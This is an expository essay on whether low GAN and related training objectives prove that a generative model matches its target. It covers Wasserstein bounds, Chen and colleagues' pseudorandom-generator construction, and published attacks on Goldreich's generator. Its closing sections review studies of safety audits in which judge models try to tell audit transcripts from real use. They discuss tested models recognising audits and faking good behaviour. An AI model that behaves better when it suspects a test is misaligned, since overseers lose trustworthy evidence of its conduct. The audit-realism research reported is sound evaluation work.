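The conditions on the generator's weights are easier to examine. An engineer can see from the architecture whether a network has as many seed variables as outputs, and can compute how much each weight matrix stretches or shrinks its input. Ordinary ReLU units map every negative number to zero, so a generator that uses them need not be injective. The theorem for injective generators also requires bounds on second and third derivatives, which are hard to verify for a large network. The target must satisfy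 the same conditions, so inspecting the trained generator is not enough.

Developers can build some constraints into the discriminator. Biau, Sangnier and Tanielian (2020), in *Some Theoretical Insights into Wasserstein GANs*, used an architecture whose weight limits make every discriminator 1-Lipschitz. This guarantees the upper half of the sandwich inequality but not the lower half, which is the one that prevents mode collapse. Many practical methods only encourage such limits. *Generative bootstrap processes* (2026) notes that its theory treats the norm constraints as exact, while practical regularisation need not enforce them exactly.

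The guarantee also requires the largest advantage that any discriminator in the class can achieve, and training a network gives only a lower bound on it. Bai and colleagues trained five discriminators from different starting points for each perturbed pair and kept the largest value. Restarts make a missed difference less likely but cannot rule it out. Bai and colleagues leave open how to make W_F small efficiently.

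### Assuming smoothness or low dimension instead

Other guarantees replace the specific generator family with a general assumption about the target. Liang assumed that the target has a density with α derivatives of bounded average size. With n samples in d dimensions, the best possible W1 error for the hardest such target shrinks like

n^(−(α + 1)/(2α + d))

when d is above 2. Singh and colleagues obtained the same upper bound in a 2018 follow-up to an earlier draft of Liang's paper. The table shows what this means in 100 dimensions.

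| Derivatives α | Error shrinks like | Samples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(−0.01) | 1.3 × 10^30 times as many |
| 10 | n^(−0.09) | about 1,900 times |
| 50 | n^(−0.26) | about 15 times |

Smoothness helps a great deal only when the number of derivatives is comparable to the dimension. To benefit from it, the generator should also fit a smoothed version of the data. Liang proved a slower rate for a GAN that fits the raw samples, and suggested that adding Gaussian noise to real samples during training can provide the smoothing.

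Liang later showed that, for smooth densities in more than two dimensions, estimating W1 between two unknown distributions from samples is about as hard as learning one of them to the same accuracy. Without stronger assumptions, a discriminator therefore cannot test closeness for every smooth target with far fewer samples than learning the target would require.

In *Statistical guarantees for generative models without domination*, Schreuder, Brunel and Dalalyan (2020) assumed a low-dimensional source instead of a smooth density. They modeled real data as the output of a function with slope at most L, applied to uniform random points in a k-dimensional cube. Applying a 1-Lipschitz discriminator to that output gives an L-Lipschitz function on the cube, so for k above 2 the sampling error with n images is at most of order L√k · n^(−1/k), however many pixels the images have. The MNIST images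 of handwritten digits have 784 pixels but an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 14. Halving the bound would take about 16,000 times as many images with k = 14, compared with about 10^236 times as many with k = 784.

Noise and corrupted data add to the error. Schreuder and colleagues proved that if the average noise is at most σ and a fraction ε of the samples can be arbitrary, no method can avoid a worst-case error of order σ + ε.

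Their guarantee does not rule out memorisation. It bounds the generator's W1 distance from the target by the error of the best available generator plus twice the W1 distance between the target and the n training samples. A generator that only reproduced those samples would have an error equal to the latter distance, which is within the bound. Schreuder and colleagues exclude exact reproduction by requiring the generator to be a continuous function of its seed, so its outputs form one connected set. A flexible continuous generator can still place almost all its output next to training samples and very little in the gaps between them. The bound is useful when n is large enough for the training samples to be close to the target in W1.

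Schreuder and colleagues also assume that training finds the generator with the smallest distance to the data. *On Deep Generative Models for Approximation and Estimation of Distributions on Manifolds* (2023) likewise proves a rate that depends on the intrinsic dimension, without assuming a smooth density. It assumes that W1 can be computed, however, and leaves the role of trained discriminators to future work. It also requires a network whose size grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension.

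*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) relaxes some of these conditions. Its rate for GANs made of ReLU networks includes the discriminators' approximation error, so it does not assume that W1 can be computed. The target also need not belong to the generator family, because the proof uses a generator large enough to approximate the training samples arbitrarily well. The result still does not rule out memorisation. *Minimax Rates for Conditional Generative Learning under Wasserstein Loss* (2026) shows how a good estimator depends on the target's smoothness. For unrestricted targets, its upper bound on the W1 error comes from using the observed samples as the estimate. For smooth targets in more than two dimensions, its estimator filters out fine-scale noise first.

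*Generative Adversarial Learning from Deterministic Processes* (2026) drops the assumption that the training data are independent random draws. Two derivatives are enough for the model's errors to converge to zero, but the paper's convergence rates require more than about d/2 derivatives, where d is the dimension of the data. For a 64-by-64-pixel colour image, that is over 6,000 derivatives.

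## Could a much larger network always find the difference?

Bai and colleagues' guarantees cover generators with a special structure, such as invertible networks. For other generators, a discriminator much larger than the generator might always detect a serious difference from the target. For example, a generator that only reproduces a list of real samples has to store that list, and a discriminator large enough to store the same list can use it to distinguish the generator's outputs from the target distribution.

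An exponentially large network would find the difference, because a single hidden layer of exponential width can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function. The best such network therefore has an advantage close to W1. Nobody can build a network that large for high-dimensional data, so the practical question is whether a polynomial-size discriminator, one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed length, can find the difference.

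Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, give strong evidence that a discriminator of polynomial size is not enough. They make the standard cryptographic assumption that local pseudorandom generators exist. Then, for a wide range of targets, there is a ReLU generator of constant depth and polynomial size whose output is at least a fixed W1 distance from the target, but no ReLU discriminator of polynomial size, depth and Lipschitz constant can detect the difference. This holds even when the discriminator is far more complex than the generator. For example, with a seed of m coordinates, the generator might have ten layers and the discriminator m^10 layers.

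Like Arora and colleagues' theorem, this one concerns the population objective, in which the averages over p and q are exact. It also covers every setting of the discriminator's weights, so neither more data nor better training would help. A small generator, similar in size to the wrong one, produces the target exactly, yet the objective hardly distinguishes the two.

### Local pseudorandom generators

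A pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of m bits into a longer string of d bits that no efficient test can distinguish from d random bits. The tests are Boolean circuits of polynomial size, and their advantage must be negligible, meaning that for every fixed a it falls below 1/m^a once m is large enough. The generator is local if each output bit depends on a number of seed bits that stays constant as the seed grows. Chen and colleagues assume that some local generator outputs at least m^c bits for a constant c above 1.

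Any pseudorandom generator can be written as a neural network, but the usual translation gives the network a Lipschitz constant exponential in the circuit's depth. This would be larger than the Lipschitz constant of any discriminator the theorem allows. A local generator avoids this problem because each output bit needs only a tiny network.

The best-known candidate comes from the computer scientist Oded Goldreich. For each output bit, the designer picks a few seed positions at random, once and for all, and makes the choice public. Only the seed is secret, and every sample uses a fresh one. In the version that Chen and colleagues tested, each output bit depends on five seed bits:

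y = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ (x₄ ∧ x₅)

Here ∧ means "and", and ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. If the five bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1, then y is 1.

Both parts of the formula are necessary. Without the "and", every output bit would be a linear equation in the seed bits, so anyone could recover the seed by Gaussian elimination. The "and" alone would give 1 only a quarter of the time. Combining it with x₁ makes 0 and 1 equally likely, because flipping x₁ always flips y.

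Each output bit must depend on at least five seed bits if the output is to be much longer than the seed. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Concrete Security of Goldreich's Pseudorandom Generator*, recount earlier proofs that efficient tests can distinguish the output of every three-bit design from random bits once it is four times as long as the seed, and that of every four-bit design once it is 24 times as long.

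### Turning the generator into a network

Chen and colleagues begin with a target that is uniform over strings of d bits. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, "exclusive or" becomes multiplication, and a few ReLU units can multiply two signs, since

ab = |a + b| − |b|

whenever a and b are +1 or −1, and |t| = max(t, 0) + max(−t, 0). Any function of k signs is a weighted sum of products of them, so a network with about k·2^k units can compute it. With k fixed, this size stays the same as the seed and the output grow.

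No polynomial-size discriminator can detect this generator. If one could, its average value on the generator's output would differ noticeably from its average on random strings. The discriminator's Lipschitz constant limits how widely its values spread on both kinds of string, so a few extreme values cannot account for the whole difference. The discriminator must therefore exceed some threshold noticeably more often on one kind than on the other. A polynomial-size circuit could compute the discriminator's value and compare it with this threshold, which would break the pseudorandom generator and contradict the assumption.

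The construction also extends to continuous targets. The generator groups its pseudorandom bits and treats each group as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, so 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.625. If the bits were truly random, n digits would give a distribution within 2^−n of the uniform one in W1. The target is the output of some network H on uniform noise, and the generator feeds its pseudorandom numbers into the same H. If a discriminator could tell the two outputs apart, running H and then the discriminator would be a polynomial-size test that distinguishes the pseudorandom bits from random ones.

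The last step replaces the random seed bits by Gaussian numbers, which GANs often use. Each number passes through a steep ramp that outputs −1 below −ξ, +1 above ξ and a straight line in between. Two ReLU units can compute it:

max(x/ξ + 1, 0) − max(x/ξ − 1, 0) − 1

Almost every Gaussian number lands outside the ramp and becomes a fair random sign. With 50 seed coordinates and ξ = 0.001, the chance that any of them lands on the ramp is at most 4%. A smaller ξ lowers this chance but makes the generator steeper. In the continuous version, a suitable ξ therefore keeps the discriminators' advantage below any chosen power 1/m^a and the generator's Lipschitz constant polynomial.

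The result is compatible with Bai and colleagues' theorem, which applies to injective generators. The ramp is not injective, because it sends every seed value above ξ to the same number.

### How far apart are the distributions?

A counting argument shows that the distributions are far apart. With a 50-bit seed and a 200-bit output, the generator can produce at most 2^50 of the 2^200 possible strings, so the total variation distance is almost 1.

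To bound W1, we need to know how close the outputs come to the strings they miss. For any one output, about 2.7 × 10^42 strings differ from it in at most 40 of the 200 coordinates. Even if these neighbourhoods never overlapped, all 2^50 of them together would contain

2^50 × 2.7 × 10^42 ≈ 3.1 × 10^57

strings, or less than 0.2% of the 1.6 × 10^60 in the target. More than 99.8% of all strings therefore differ from every output in over a fifth of their coordinates. If distance is the number of differing coordinates, W1 is at least 40. A generator that always produced the same string would have a W1 of 100.

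Chen and colleagues need only a constant lower bound on W1, and theirs is weaker. They measure Euclidean distance between strings of +1 and −1, so two different strings are at least 2 apart. Nearly all of the target's strings are not outputs, so W1 is at least nearly 2. Two random strings are typically 20 apart, so this bound alone would allow a fairly small relative error. The counting argument rules out such a small error, because strings that differ in 41 coordinates are 12.8 apart.

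The gap grows as the output gets longer relative to the seed. If 4,096 seed bits become 82,500 output bits, a typical string differs from the nearest output in at least about 37% of its coordinates, compared with 50% for two random strings.

The list generator is far from its target for the same reason, but storing a list of 2^50 strings would take 28 petabytes. Goldreich's generator can be described in 750 bytes, which hold the positions of five seed bits for each of its 200 output bits. That description is short enough for a small network, and if the assumption is right, no polynomial-size discriminator can exploit the generator's enormous list of possible outputs.

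### Which targets are diverse enough?

For continuous targets, Chen and colleagues require the target to be diverse. A distribution is (N, β)-diverse if every distribution on at most N points is at least β away from it in W1. A generator with an m-bit seed has at most 2^m outputs, so if the target is (2^m, β)-diverse, the generator's distribution is at least β away from it in W1. Replacing the bits with Gaussian seeds changes this only slightly.

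The uniform distribution on a unit cube is diverse in high dimensions. In 200 dimensions, Chen and colleagues' bound gives β = 1/2 for any N up to about 2^346. The seed can therefore have more bits than the output has coordinates, because each coordinate is a real number that can carry many bits. Chen and colleagues also prove that random leaky ReLU networks produce diverse outputs with high probability if each layer is at least 10% wider than the one before.

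They argue that any reasonable distribution of real images is diverse because it does not concentrate around a few images. That is convincing when N is small, but the theorem needs N = 2^m, where m is the seed length and must be large enough for security. With 512 seed bits, N is about 10^154. If common image sets have an intrinsic dimension of only about 20, then, ignoring constants, 10^154 points could cover the surface the images lie on with gaps of about one fifty-millionth of its width. A generator with that many outputs could be extremely close to the target, so the theorem may not apply. It applies most clearly to targets whose intrinsic dimension grows almost in proportion to the seed length.

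### Four trained discriminators

Chen and colleagues also tested the five-bit generator, with a 50-bit seed and a 200-bit output, against ordinary discriminators. They trained four networks, with one to four hidden layers of 200 units each, using the DCGAN loss. On test data, the loss of all four stayed above the chance value of 2 log 2, so none did better than guessing, although the two distributions are far apart in W1.

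This is good evidence that standard training fails on such a generator, but it does not show that the generator is secure at this size. Checking one string against all 2^50 seeds, at a billion seeds per second, would take 13 days. One could also look for repeated outputs, since a batch of about 40 million would probably contain a repeat.

There is a much faster method. Yang and colleagues describe an attack from 2018, by Couteau and colleagues, that guesses a few seed bits and solves for the rest. If x₄ is known, x₄ ∧ x₅ is either 0 or x₅, and the equation for that output bit becomes linear. In the experiment, each seed bit appears in an "and" about eight times, so a handful of correct guesses gives enough linear equations to find the whole seed. For a seed of n bits and m output bits, the expected number of guesses is at most

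n²/(2m) + 1,

rounded down. For n = 50 and m = 200, that is 7. An attacker would then have at most about 128 combinations to try, each requiring the solution of a system with 50 unknowns. That adds up to some 16 million elementary steps, which a laptop can perform in well under a second. If the recovered seed reproduces the string, the string came from the generator, because a random string almost never has a seed.

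For this particular generator, a much larger network could find the difference, because with the right weights it could carry out the same steps. The tested networks had only about 40,000 to 160,000 weights, so they may have been too small, or training may have missed a solution. The theorem concerns discriminators that grow only polynomially as the seed grows.

### Attacks on longer seeds

The 2018 study proposed seed and output lengths meant to be secure, but Yang and colleagues broke all of them. Their first attack chooses each guess based on the values already guessed, so that more bits can be deduced without guessing. Their second attack also uses probabilities to infer the remaining bits, as an error-correcting decoder does. The table shows the estimated number of operations for the shortest and longest seeds at each intended security level. At the 80-bit level, an attack should take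 at least 2^80 operations.

| Intended security | Seed bits | Output bits | 2018 attack | Yang's first attack | Yang's second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 512 | about 1,080 | 2^91 | 2^61 | 2^52 |
| 80 bits | 4,096 | about 82,500 | 2^91 | 2^68 | 2^58 |
| 128 bits | 512 | about 690 | 2^140 | 2^79 | 2^68 |
| 128 bits | 4,096 | about 47,600 | 2^140 | 2^100 | 2^78 |

These results do not refute the assumption behind Chen and colleagues' theorem, though they matter to anyone who wants to use the generator. If the output length is n^s, the exponent in the first attack's running time grows like n^(2−s)/4. For s = 1.2 this is n^0.8/4, so the running time grows faster than any polynomial, and a longer seed restores security. Yang and colleagues say that the attacks do not affect the generator's theoretical significance, but they recommend more complex formulas where security matters.

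However, the output cannot be arbitrarily long. *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (2025) cites a proof that, whatever formula the designer chooses, an efficient algorithm can recover the seed once the output is long enough. When each output depends on five seed bits, the limit is about n^1.5 log n. The theorem requires only some exponent above 1, so the output can stay below this limit, and formulas that use more seed bits have higher limits.

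There is also evidence for the assumption. Chen and colleagues list several broad families of algorithms that provably cannot break Goldreich's generator, including linear tests and certain backtracking searches. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Distinguishing Distributions and Applications to Security of Goldreich's PRG* (2020) proves security against algorithms with limited memory that read the output as a stream, for formulas that stay balanced even when a large enough constant number of their inputs are fixed. Each proof rules out one kind of attack, so a polynomial-time attack of another kind remains possible.

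### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a well-known conjecture about hard problems, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of clauses with three variables each can be true. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, for some constant c above 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

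2^O(n log log n / √log n),

apart from a polynomial factor. The algorithm also works when the clauses have any other fixed number of variables.

The new algorithm therefore applies to Goldreich's generator. Each output bit rules out 16 of the 32 possible values of its five seed bits, and each exclusion can be written as one five-variable clause. A 200-bit output becomes a formula with 3,200 clauses, which can be true exactly when some seed produces that output. So the algorithm can recognise the generator's outputs in fewer than 2^(cn) steps for every c, once n is large enough.

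But the new algorithm is slower than existing attacks. If the output length is n^s with s above 1, guessing bits takes about 2^(n^(2−s)/4) steps. That exponent is a smaller power of n, while the new algorithm's exponent is only slightly below n. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that it is still plausible that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε above 0. The refutation therefore barely changes the known security of the five-bit generator.

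It also does not provide a practical attack. Majdoddin's *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that even an improved version of Anthropic's algorithm would beat the best earlier methods on general 3-SAT only above about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version will ever beat the standard solvers people use in practice.

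Chen and colleagues' theorem depends on security against polynomial-time attackers, and the new algorithms are far from polynomial. But a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would prove that P = NP, and then no pseudorandom generator would be secure. Anyone can quickly check whether a given seed produces a given string, and if P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could also decide whether any such seed exists. P versus NP remains open, as Computational Complexity noted in November 2026.

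Even a proof that P and NP differ would not establish that local pseudorandom generators exist. It would show that some problems are hard in the worst case, but cryptography needs problems that are hard on typical inputs. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) say it is unknown whether worst-case hardness implies hardness on typical inputs, and whether hardness on typical inputs supports secure cryptography. The existence of local pseudorandom generators is therefore a well-supported conjecture, but a hypothesis that had stood since 1999 has been overturned, which is a reason not to treat this one as a fact.

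### Why nobody can prove it outright

It would be better to prove, without any assumption, that a specific generator fools neural networks. Chen and colleagues show that even a weak version of this would be a breakthrough in complexity theory. Suppose an explicit generator, one that a polynomial-time algorithm can evaluate, stretches m uniform random numbers into about m log m numbers. A proof that it fools all ReLU networks of a certain constant depth whose size is only slightly more than proportional to the output length would give new lower bounds for threshold circuits. These circuits are built from gates that check whether a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold.

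To see why, we can convert the generator into one that works on bits and define h(x) as 1 if some seed produces the string x and −1 otherwise. Almost no random strings have a seed, so a circuit that computed h correctly on noticeably more than half of an even mix of generated and random strings could tell the two kinds apart. ReLU networks can simulate threshold circuits of similar size and depth, so a generator that fools the networks also fools the circuits. Therefore no such circuit computes h much better than chance on this mix.

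Even small improvements of this sort are hard to obtain for threshold circuits. Chen and colleagues reported in 2022 that the best lower bound for constant-depth threshold circuits dated from 1997. The 1997 result was that such circuits need slightly more than n wires to compute whether the number of ones among n bits is odd. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved that a modestly stronger bound would separate two standard complexity classes, TC⁰ and NC¹. It would show that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size cannot do everything that ordinary circuits of logarithmic depth can.

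Arora and colleagues' theorem avoids this obstacle because it shows that suitable lists exist without giving a short formula for computing one. Chen and colleagues' generator has a short formula, but their result relies on an unproven assumption.

### Would training ever produce such a generator?

Chen and colleagues concede that GAN training is very unlikely to produce their generator, which is designed to hide its structure. There is no evidence that gradient descent on photographs produces anything similar.

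The objection limits what the theorem implies about trained models, but a low objective alone still does not show that a generator is close to its target. If training did reach a generator like the one in the theorem, replacing it with a perfect one would barely lower the objective, even when the discriminator class includes every network of polynomial size. Ruling out such a generator therefore requires a further reason, based on how the model was built or trained.

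Chen and colleagues suggest looking for that reason in the training dynamics, which might steer generators away from these solutions. Proving this would require analyzing how the generator's weights change during training, as well as what the discriminators can detect. They also suggest that closeness in W1 may be too strict a goal if no efficient algorithm can tell the two distributions apart.

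## If no efficient test finds the difference, does it matter?

Chen and colleagues suggest that closeness in W1 may be too strict a goal. The programs that process generated samples presumably run in polynomial time, and people in effect do too. A generator that fools all polynomial-time algorithms should therefore serve both as well as the real distribution would.

Suppose one efficient program uses a sample and another scores the result between 0 and 1. Together they form a discriminator, because they turn a sample into a number. If no efficient discriminator has an advantage above ε, the average score on generated samples is within ε of the average on real ones. For example, an engineer might use random bits to simulate a queue and estimate how often it overflows. If pseudorandom bits gave a noticeably different estimate, the simulation would be an efficient test that distinguishes them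 from random bits, and no such test exists for a secure generator.

Uses that take k samples at once need a smaller ε, because their scores can differ by up to kε. One example is training a classifier on 10,000 generated images and scoring it on real photographs. An ε of 0.05 gives no guarantee in this case, but an ε of one in a million limits the change in average accuracy to one percentage point. By the same reasoning, the classifiers that Santurkar and colleagues trained on generated faces were an efficient test that those GANs failed.

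### Predictions that no test can refute

Chen and colleagues point to an existing definition of closeness that takes computation into account. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, wanted to know what it means for a prediction about one person to be right. If a program gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving five years, nobody can run those five years again to check. They therefore treat the program as a generative model. It keeps the real patients and replaces each real outcome with a random one, drawn with the predicted probability. The predictions are ε-outcome-indistinguishable if, for every test in a stated class,

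|Pr(test accepts a patient with the real outcome) − Pr(test accepts a patient with the simulated outcome)| ≤ ε.

Suppose that half of all patients are certain to survive and the other half certain to die, but no efficient algorithm can guess which group a patient is in noticeably better than chance. A program that predicts 50% for everyone then passes every efficient test, although it is wrong about every patient. The total variation distance between real and simulated records is 1/2, so a discriminator with unlimited computing power would be 75% accurate. Dwork and colleagues regard the 50% prediction as the best computationally feasible understanding. A doctor with ordinary computers probably could not do better.

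How demanding the definition is depends on what the tests can see. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits the program. If the board sees only patients and outcomes, or also the program's predictions for those patients, a fairly small program can pass the audit. When the tests are circuits with s gates, the program needs only s/ε² gates, up to a constant factor, however complicated the real outcomes are. If the board can also ask for predictions on t patients of its own choosing, their construction needs about s·t^(c/ε²) gates for some constant c. With ε = 0.05, the exponent is 400c.

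They also proved, under plausible complexity assumptions, that some blow-up of this kind is unavoidable when the board can query the program or read its code. They take this as a scientific argument for letting auditors query risk-scoring algorithms instead of only showing auditors past predictions.

### The model must keep up with the tests

The programs in Dwork and colleagues' theorem are larger than the tests they pass. *Generative Models of Huge Objects* (Hu, Livni-Navon and Reingold, 2023) shows that this is hard to avoid. The paper studies models that imitate a single enormous object, such as a social network or a function f on all n-bit strings. The tests see random pairs (x, f(x)), and the learner learns about f only from samples.

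A pseudorandom generator can fool discriminators far larger than itself, but its target is simple and known in advance. For some other targets, no model can do this. Hu and colleagues proved that for any size W not too close to 2^n, there is a target function and a test with nW gates, up to logarithmic factors, that distinguishes the function from every model with at most W gates with advantage above 1/3.

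The test accepts a pair (x, y) if y = f(x), so it always accepts real pairs. To show that some f defeats every model of size W, we draw f at random from a family whose values on any k inputs are independent coin flips, with k a large multiple of W log W. The probability that a given model agrees with f on at least two thirds of inputs is then exponentially small in k. There are only 2^(W log W) models of size W, up to a constant factor in the exponent, so by the union bound some f defeats them all. This reverses the roles in Arora and colleagues' result, because one test defeats every generator of a given size.

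Hu and colleagues conclude that the model and its learner must be "computationally comparable or stronger than the distinguishers". The learner must also be able to learn the tests. Suppose it produces a predictor that fools every test in a class to within ε, and one of those tests is f, the rule being predicted. The predictor's average error is then at most ε, so rounding its predictions to 0 or 1 gives the wrong answer on at most a fraction 2ε of inputs. A learner that can fool the whole class can therefore learn every rule in it, which no efficient learner can do if the class includes pseudorandom functions.

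When the target is real data, a model of any fixed size may be unable to pass every efficient test. A more realistic goal is a model that passes all tests up to a stated size and is itself larger than those tests.

### A guarantee for next-token prediction

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that language models can reach this goal without a discriminator. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training minimises the next-token loss, which is the average negative log of the probability the model gave each real token.

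A next-k-token distinguisher reads the beginning of a real document and then k more tokens, which are either the real continuation or one generated by the model. It outputs 0 or 1. For example, it might output 1 if the continuation contains an arithmetic mistake. Its advantage is its average output on the model's continuations minus its average output on the real ones, with both averages taken over all positions in real documents.

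The theorem concerns recurrent networks, which read a text token by token and carry a memory forward. It is enough to minimise the next-token loss at two neighbouring network sizes, with the starting size chosen at random from a suitable range. With probability at least 0.9, the result is a model against which no recurrent network with at most ℓ units and a bounded running time has an advantage above ε. The size of the model is of order

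(k²/ε⁴) × (ℓ + k),

and does not depend on the length of the documents.

The proof shows how to use any successful distinguisher d to improve the model. The modified model divides the text into blocks of k tokens. For each block, it multiplies the original model's probability of every possible continuation by e^(−αd), where α is the distinguisher's advantage, and rescales so the probabilities add to 1. This makes the continuations that d flags less likely. With the best choice of where the blocks begin, the next-token loss falls by at least α²/(4k).

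A slightly larger recurrent network can carry out this correction. So if the best network of the next size up lowers the loss by less than ε²/(4k), no distinguisher of the stated size has an advantage above ε. The loss starts at the logarithm of the vocabulary size, for a model that guesses uniformly, and can't fall below zero, so larger drops can happen at only a limited number of sizes. Choosing the starting size from a range ten times as long makes it unlikely that the chosen size is one of them.

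Nobody has to find the distinguisher or know what it looks for. An older argument uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the advantage by √(kg/2), where g is how far the model's loss per token is above the lowest possible loss. To guarantee an advantage below 0.05 with k = 10, this bound needs g to be below 0.0005 nats, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss on real text that precisely. Cao and Vempala's condition instead compares the losses of two trained models.

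With k = 10 and ε = 0.05, k²/ε⁴ is 16 million, so fooling distinguishers with 1,000 units takes a model with about 16 billion units, ignoring constants. The running time is much worse, because each correction sums over every possible continuation of k tokens. Even with an alphabet of two tokens, the bound on the number of steps per token is around 10^16,000.

A long running time seems unavoidable for a language model writing some texts, such as documents that state a large number and then list its prime factors. Once the model has written the number, it must factor it to continue, which is believed to be intractable. A small network can check the list by multiplying the factors and testing that they are prime, so a fast model will fail a small test. A program that can write the document in any order avoids this difficulty by choosing the primes first and multiplying them.

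The theorem also assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss on the true distribution, and it does not bound how much text this would take. It covers the k tokens after a prefix of real text, but not what the model writes later, when its own output is part of the prefix. Since the advantage is an average over positions, an ε of 0.05 allows the model to be badly wrong at one position in twenty.

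### What the argument leaves out

The argument for computational closeness assumes a generator that fools every efficient test, but an experiment tries only one or a few trained networks. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, for instance, all four networks missed a difference that a test run on a laptop could have found.

A user may also have more information or computing power than the test had. Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, illustrate this with a coin toss that decides who goes first in a game. The toss is fair if the person calling it relies on eyesight, but not if that person has sensors that measure how the coin leaves the hand and a computer fast enough to predict how it will land. Similarly, Goldreich's strings look random to someone who sees only the strings, but anyone who learns the seed can predict every bit.

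Rare events are a problem even for the best possible test. Suppose an insurer uses a generative model to simulate storms. In reality, a storm that costs a billion dollars occurs in one year in 1,000. The model never produces such a storm but is otherwise perfect. The best possible advantage is only 0.001, but the expected annual loss is zero under the model and a million dollars in reality. The original argument still holds, but it only covers results scored between 0 and 1, and these losses go up to a billion dollars. Cryptographers avoid the problem by requiring the advantage to be negligible, which is a far stronger condition than classifier accuracy near 50%.

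Some people also want variety for its own sake, and a generator can pass every efficient test without providing it. For example, if a generator computes a 200-bit string from a 50-bit seed, a password made from that string has at most 50 bits of unpredictability.

Hu and colleagues partly address properties of this kind by adding a separate requirement, truthfulness, which means that everything the model generates must have a stated global property. For example, if f equals 1 on exactly a million inputs, so must every function the model produces. Efficient tests can't enforce this, because an exact count requires reading all 2^n values, but they built models that satisfy the requirement by design and also pass the tests.

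In cryptography, a difference can matter even if no efficient test finds it. A pseudorandom function on 128-bit strings looks like a random permutation to anyone who makes far fewer than 2^64 queries. But a permutation never sends two inputs to the same output, and applications that must recover the input from the output depend on this.

Murty and colleagues conclude that a claim to have matched something is meaningful only if it specifies the evaluator. In their framework, a model and an evaluator each learn from separate samples of some ability, such as answering a type of question. The evaluator then questions the model, basing each question on earlier answers, and decides whether the answers come from the real thing. The model passes if, with high probability, the evaluator accepts it about as often as it accepts the real thing. A fixed benchmark is a weak evaluator of this kind because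 it only compares answers with a stored list.

They argue that evaluators need more resources as models get more, and that an evaluator derived from a model can't support the claim about that same model. They also warn that the definition doesn't cover uses outside the evaluator class and must not become a "rubber stamp" for deployment.

### A judge model that could not spot the safety tests

Researchers who test AI systems for misbehaviour now use the same kind of evidence. They often run audits in which one model plays the user and the computer environment for the model being tested. The results mean little if the tested model recognises the test and behaves better than it would in real use. Researchers therefore ask a judge model to tell audit transcripts from real ones. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the audit transcript as more realistic than the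 real one, so chance level is 50%. Anthropic argues on its alignment blog that models that have a hard time telling audits from real use are less likely to be able to fake good behaviour during audits.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) started from people's real sessions with a coding assistant. They cut each session at a natural point and had the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash continue it as the auditor. The audited models were Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

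DeepSeek V4 Flash, again the judge, compared 90 of these audits with 30 other real sessions, and the audits had a win rate of 0.42. The real sessions that the audits continued had a win rate of 0.43 against the same 30. The paired difference was −0.012 (95% confidence interval −0.040 to 0.015). Cutting the transcripts to equal length barely changed the result (0.44 versus 0.45). Audits that the auditor wrote from scratch had a win rate of only 0.29, so the judge could detect some artificial transcripts.

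Lim and Neo conclude that the judge cannot reliably distinguish the continuations from their source sessions. The evidence is fairly narrow. The 90 audits came from only ten sessions, and each transcript began with genuine text, which would make it look realistic whatever followed. Differences between sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in win rates. The same model wrote the artificial parts and judged the transcripts, so it may have been less able to detect patterns in its own output. By Murty and colleagues' standard, this is close to self-evaluation. Lim and Neo mention the small sample and a possible bias towards models from the same family.

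An audit measures the target's behaviour, so what matters is whether the target recognises the audit as a test. Lim and Neo searched all 900 of their audits for signs that the target suspected a test. They found five uncertain cases and none in which the target said so outright, compared with one flagged case in 100 real sessions. In one of the five, Kimi K3 wrote that an invented checksum looked like a "fake mocked value". A target can also recognise a test without writing that it has.

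In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used another copy of each target model as the judge. They also tried to make the audits more realistic by having the auditor draft several versions of each step and revise them using the target model's criticism.

| Target and judge | Win rate of ordinary audits | Win rate after revision |
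|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

All four judges could usually tell the audits from real use, even after revision. The scenarios and real transcripts differed from Lim and Neo's, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they suggest that DeepSeek V4 Flash's difficulty is weak evidence of what other models would notice. The improvement may also be partly specific to the judge, because the model that measured realism had also guided the revisions.

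A single judge can give different answers depending on how researchers ask. In *measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile*, Menon showed two Claude models the same pairs of transcripts in both orders. Audits did better when they came second, by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and by 7 to 9 with Opus 4.5. With the order balanced, the audits' win rate was 28% to 45% for Sonnet and 4.4% to 7% for Opus. Menon also had the same judges rate each transcript on its own, from 0 for definitely synthetic to 10 for definitely real. Averaged over three ratings, no audit scored higher than any real transcript. Sonnet 4.5 had come close to chance on some of the pairs, but it could separate the two kinds of transcript when it rated them one at a time.

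## What does a classifier test at chance accuracy establish?

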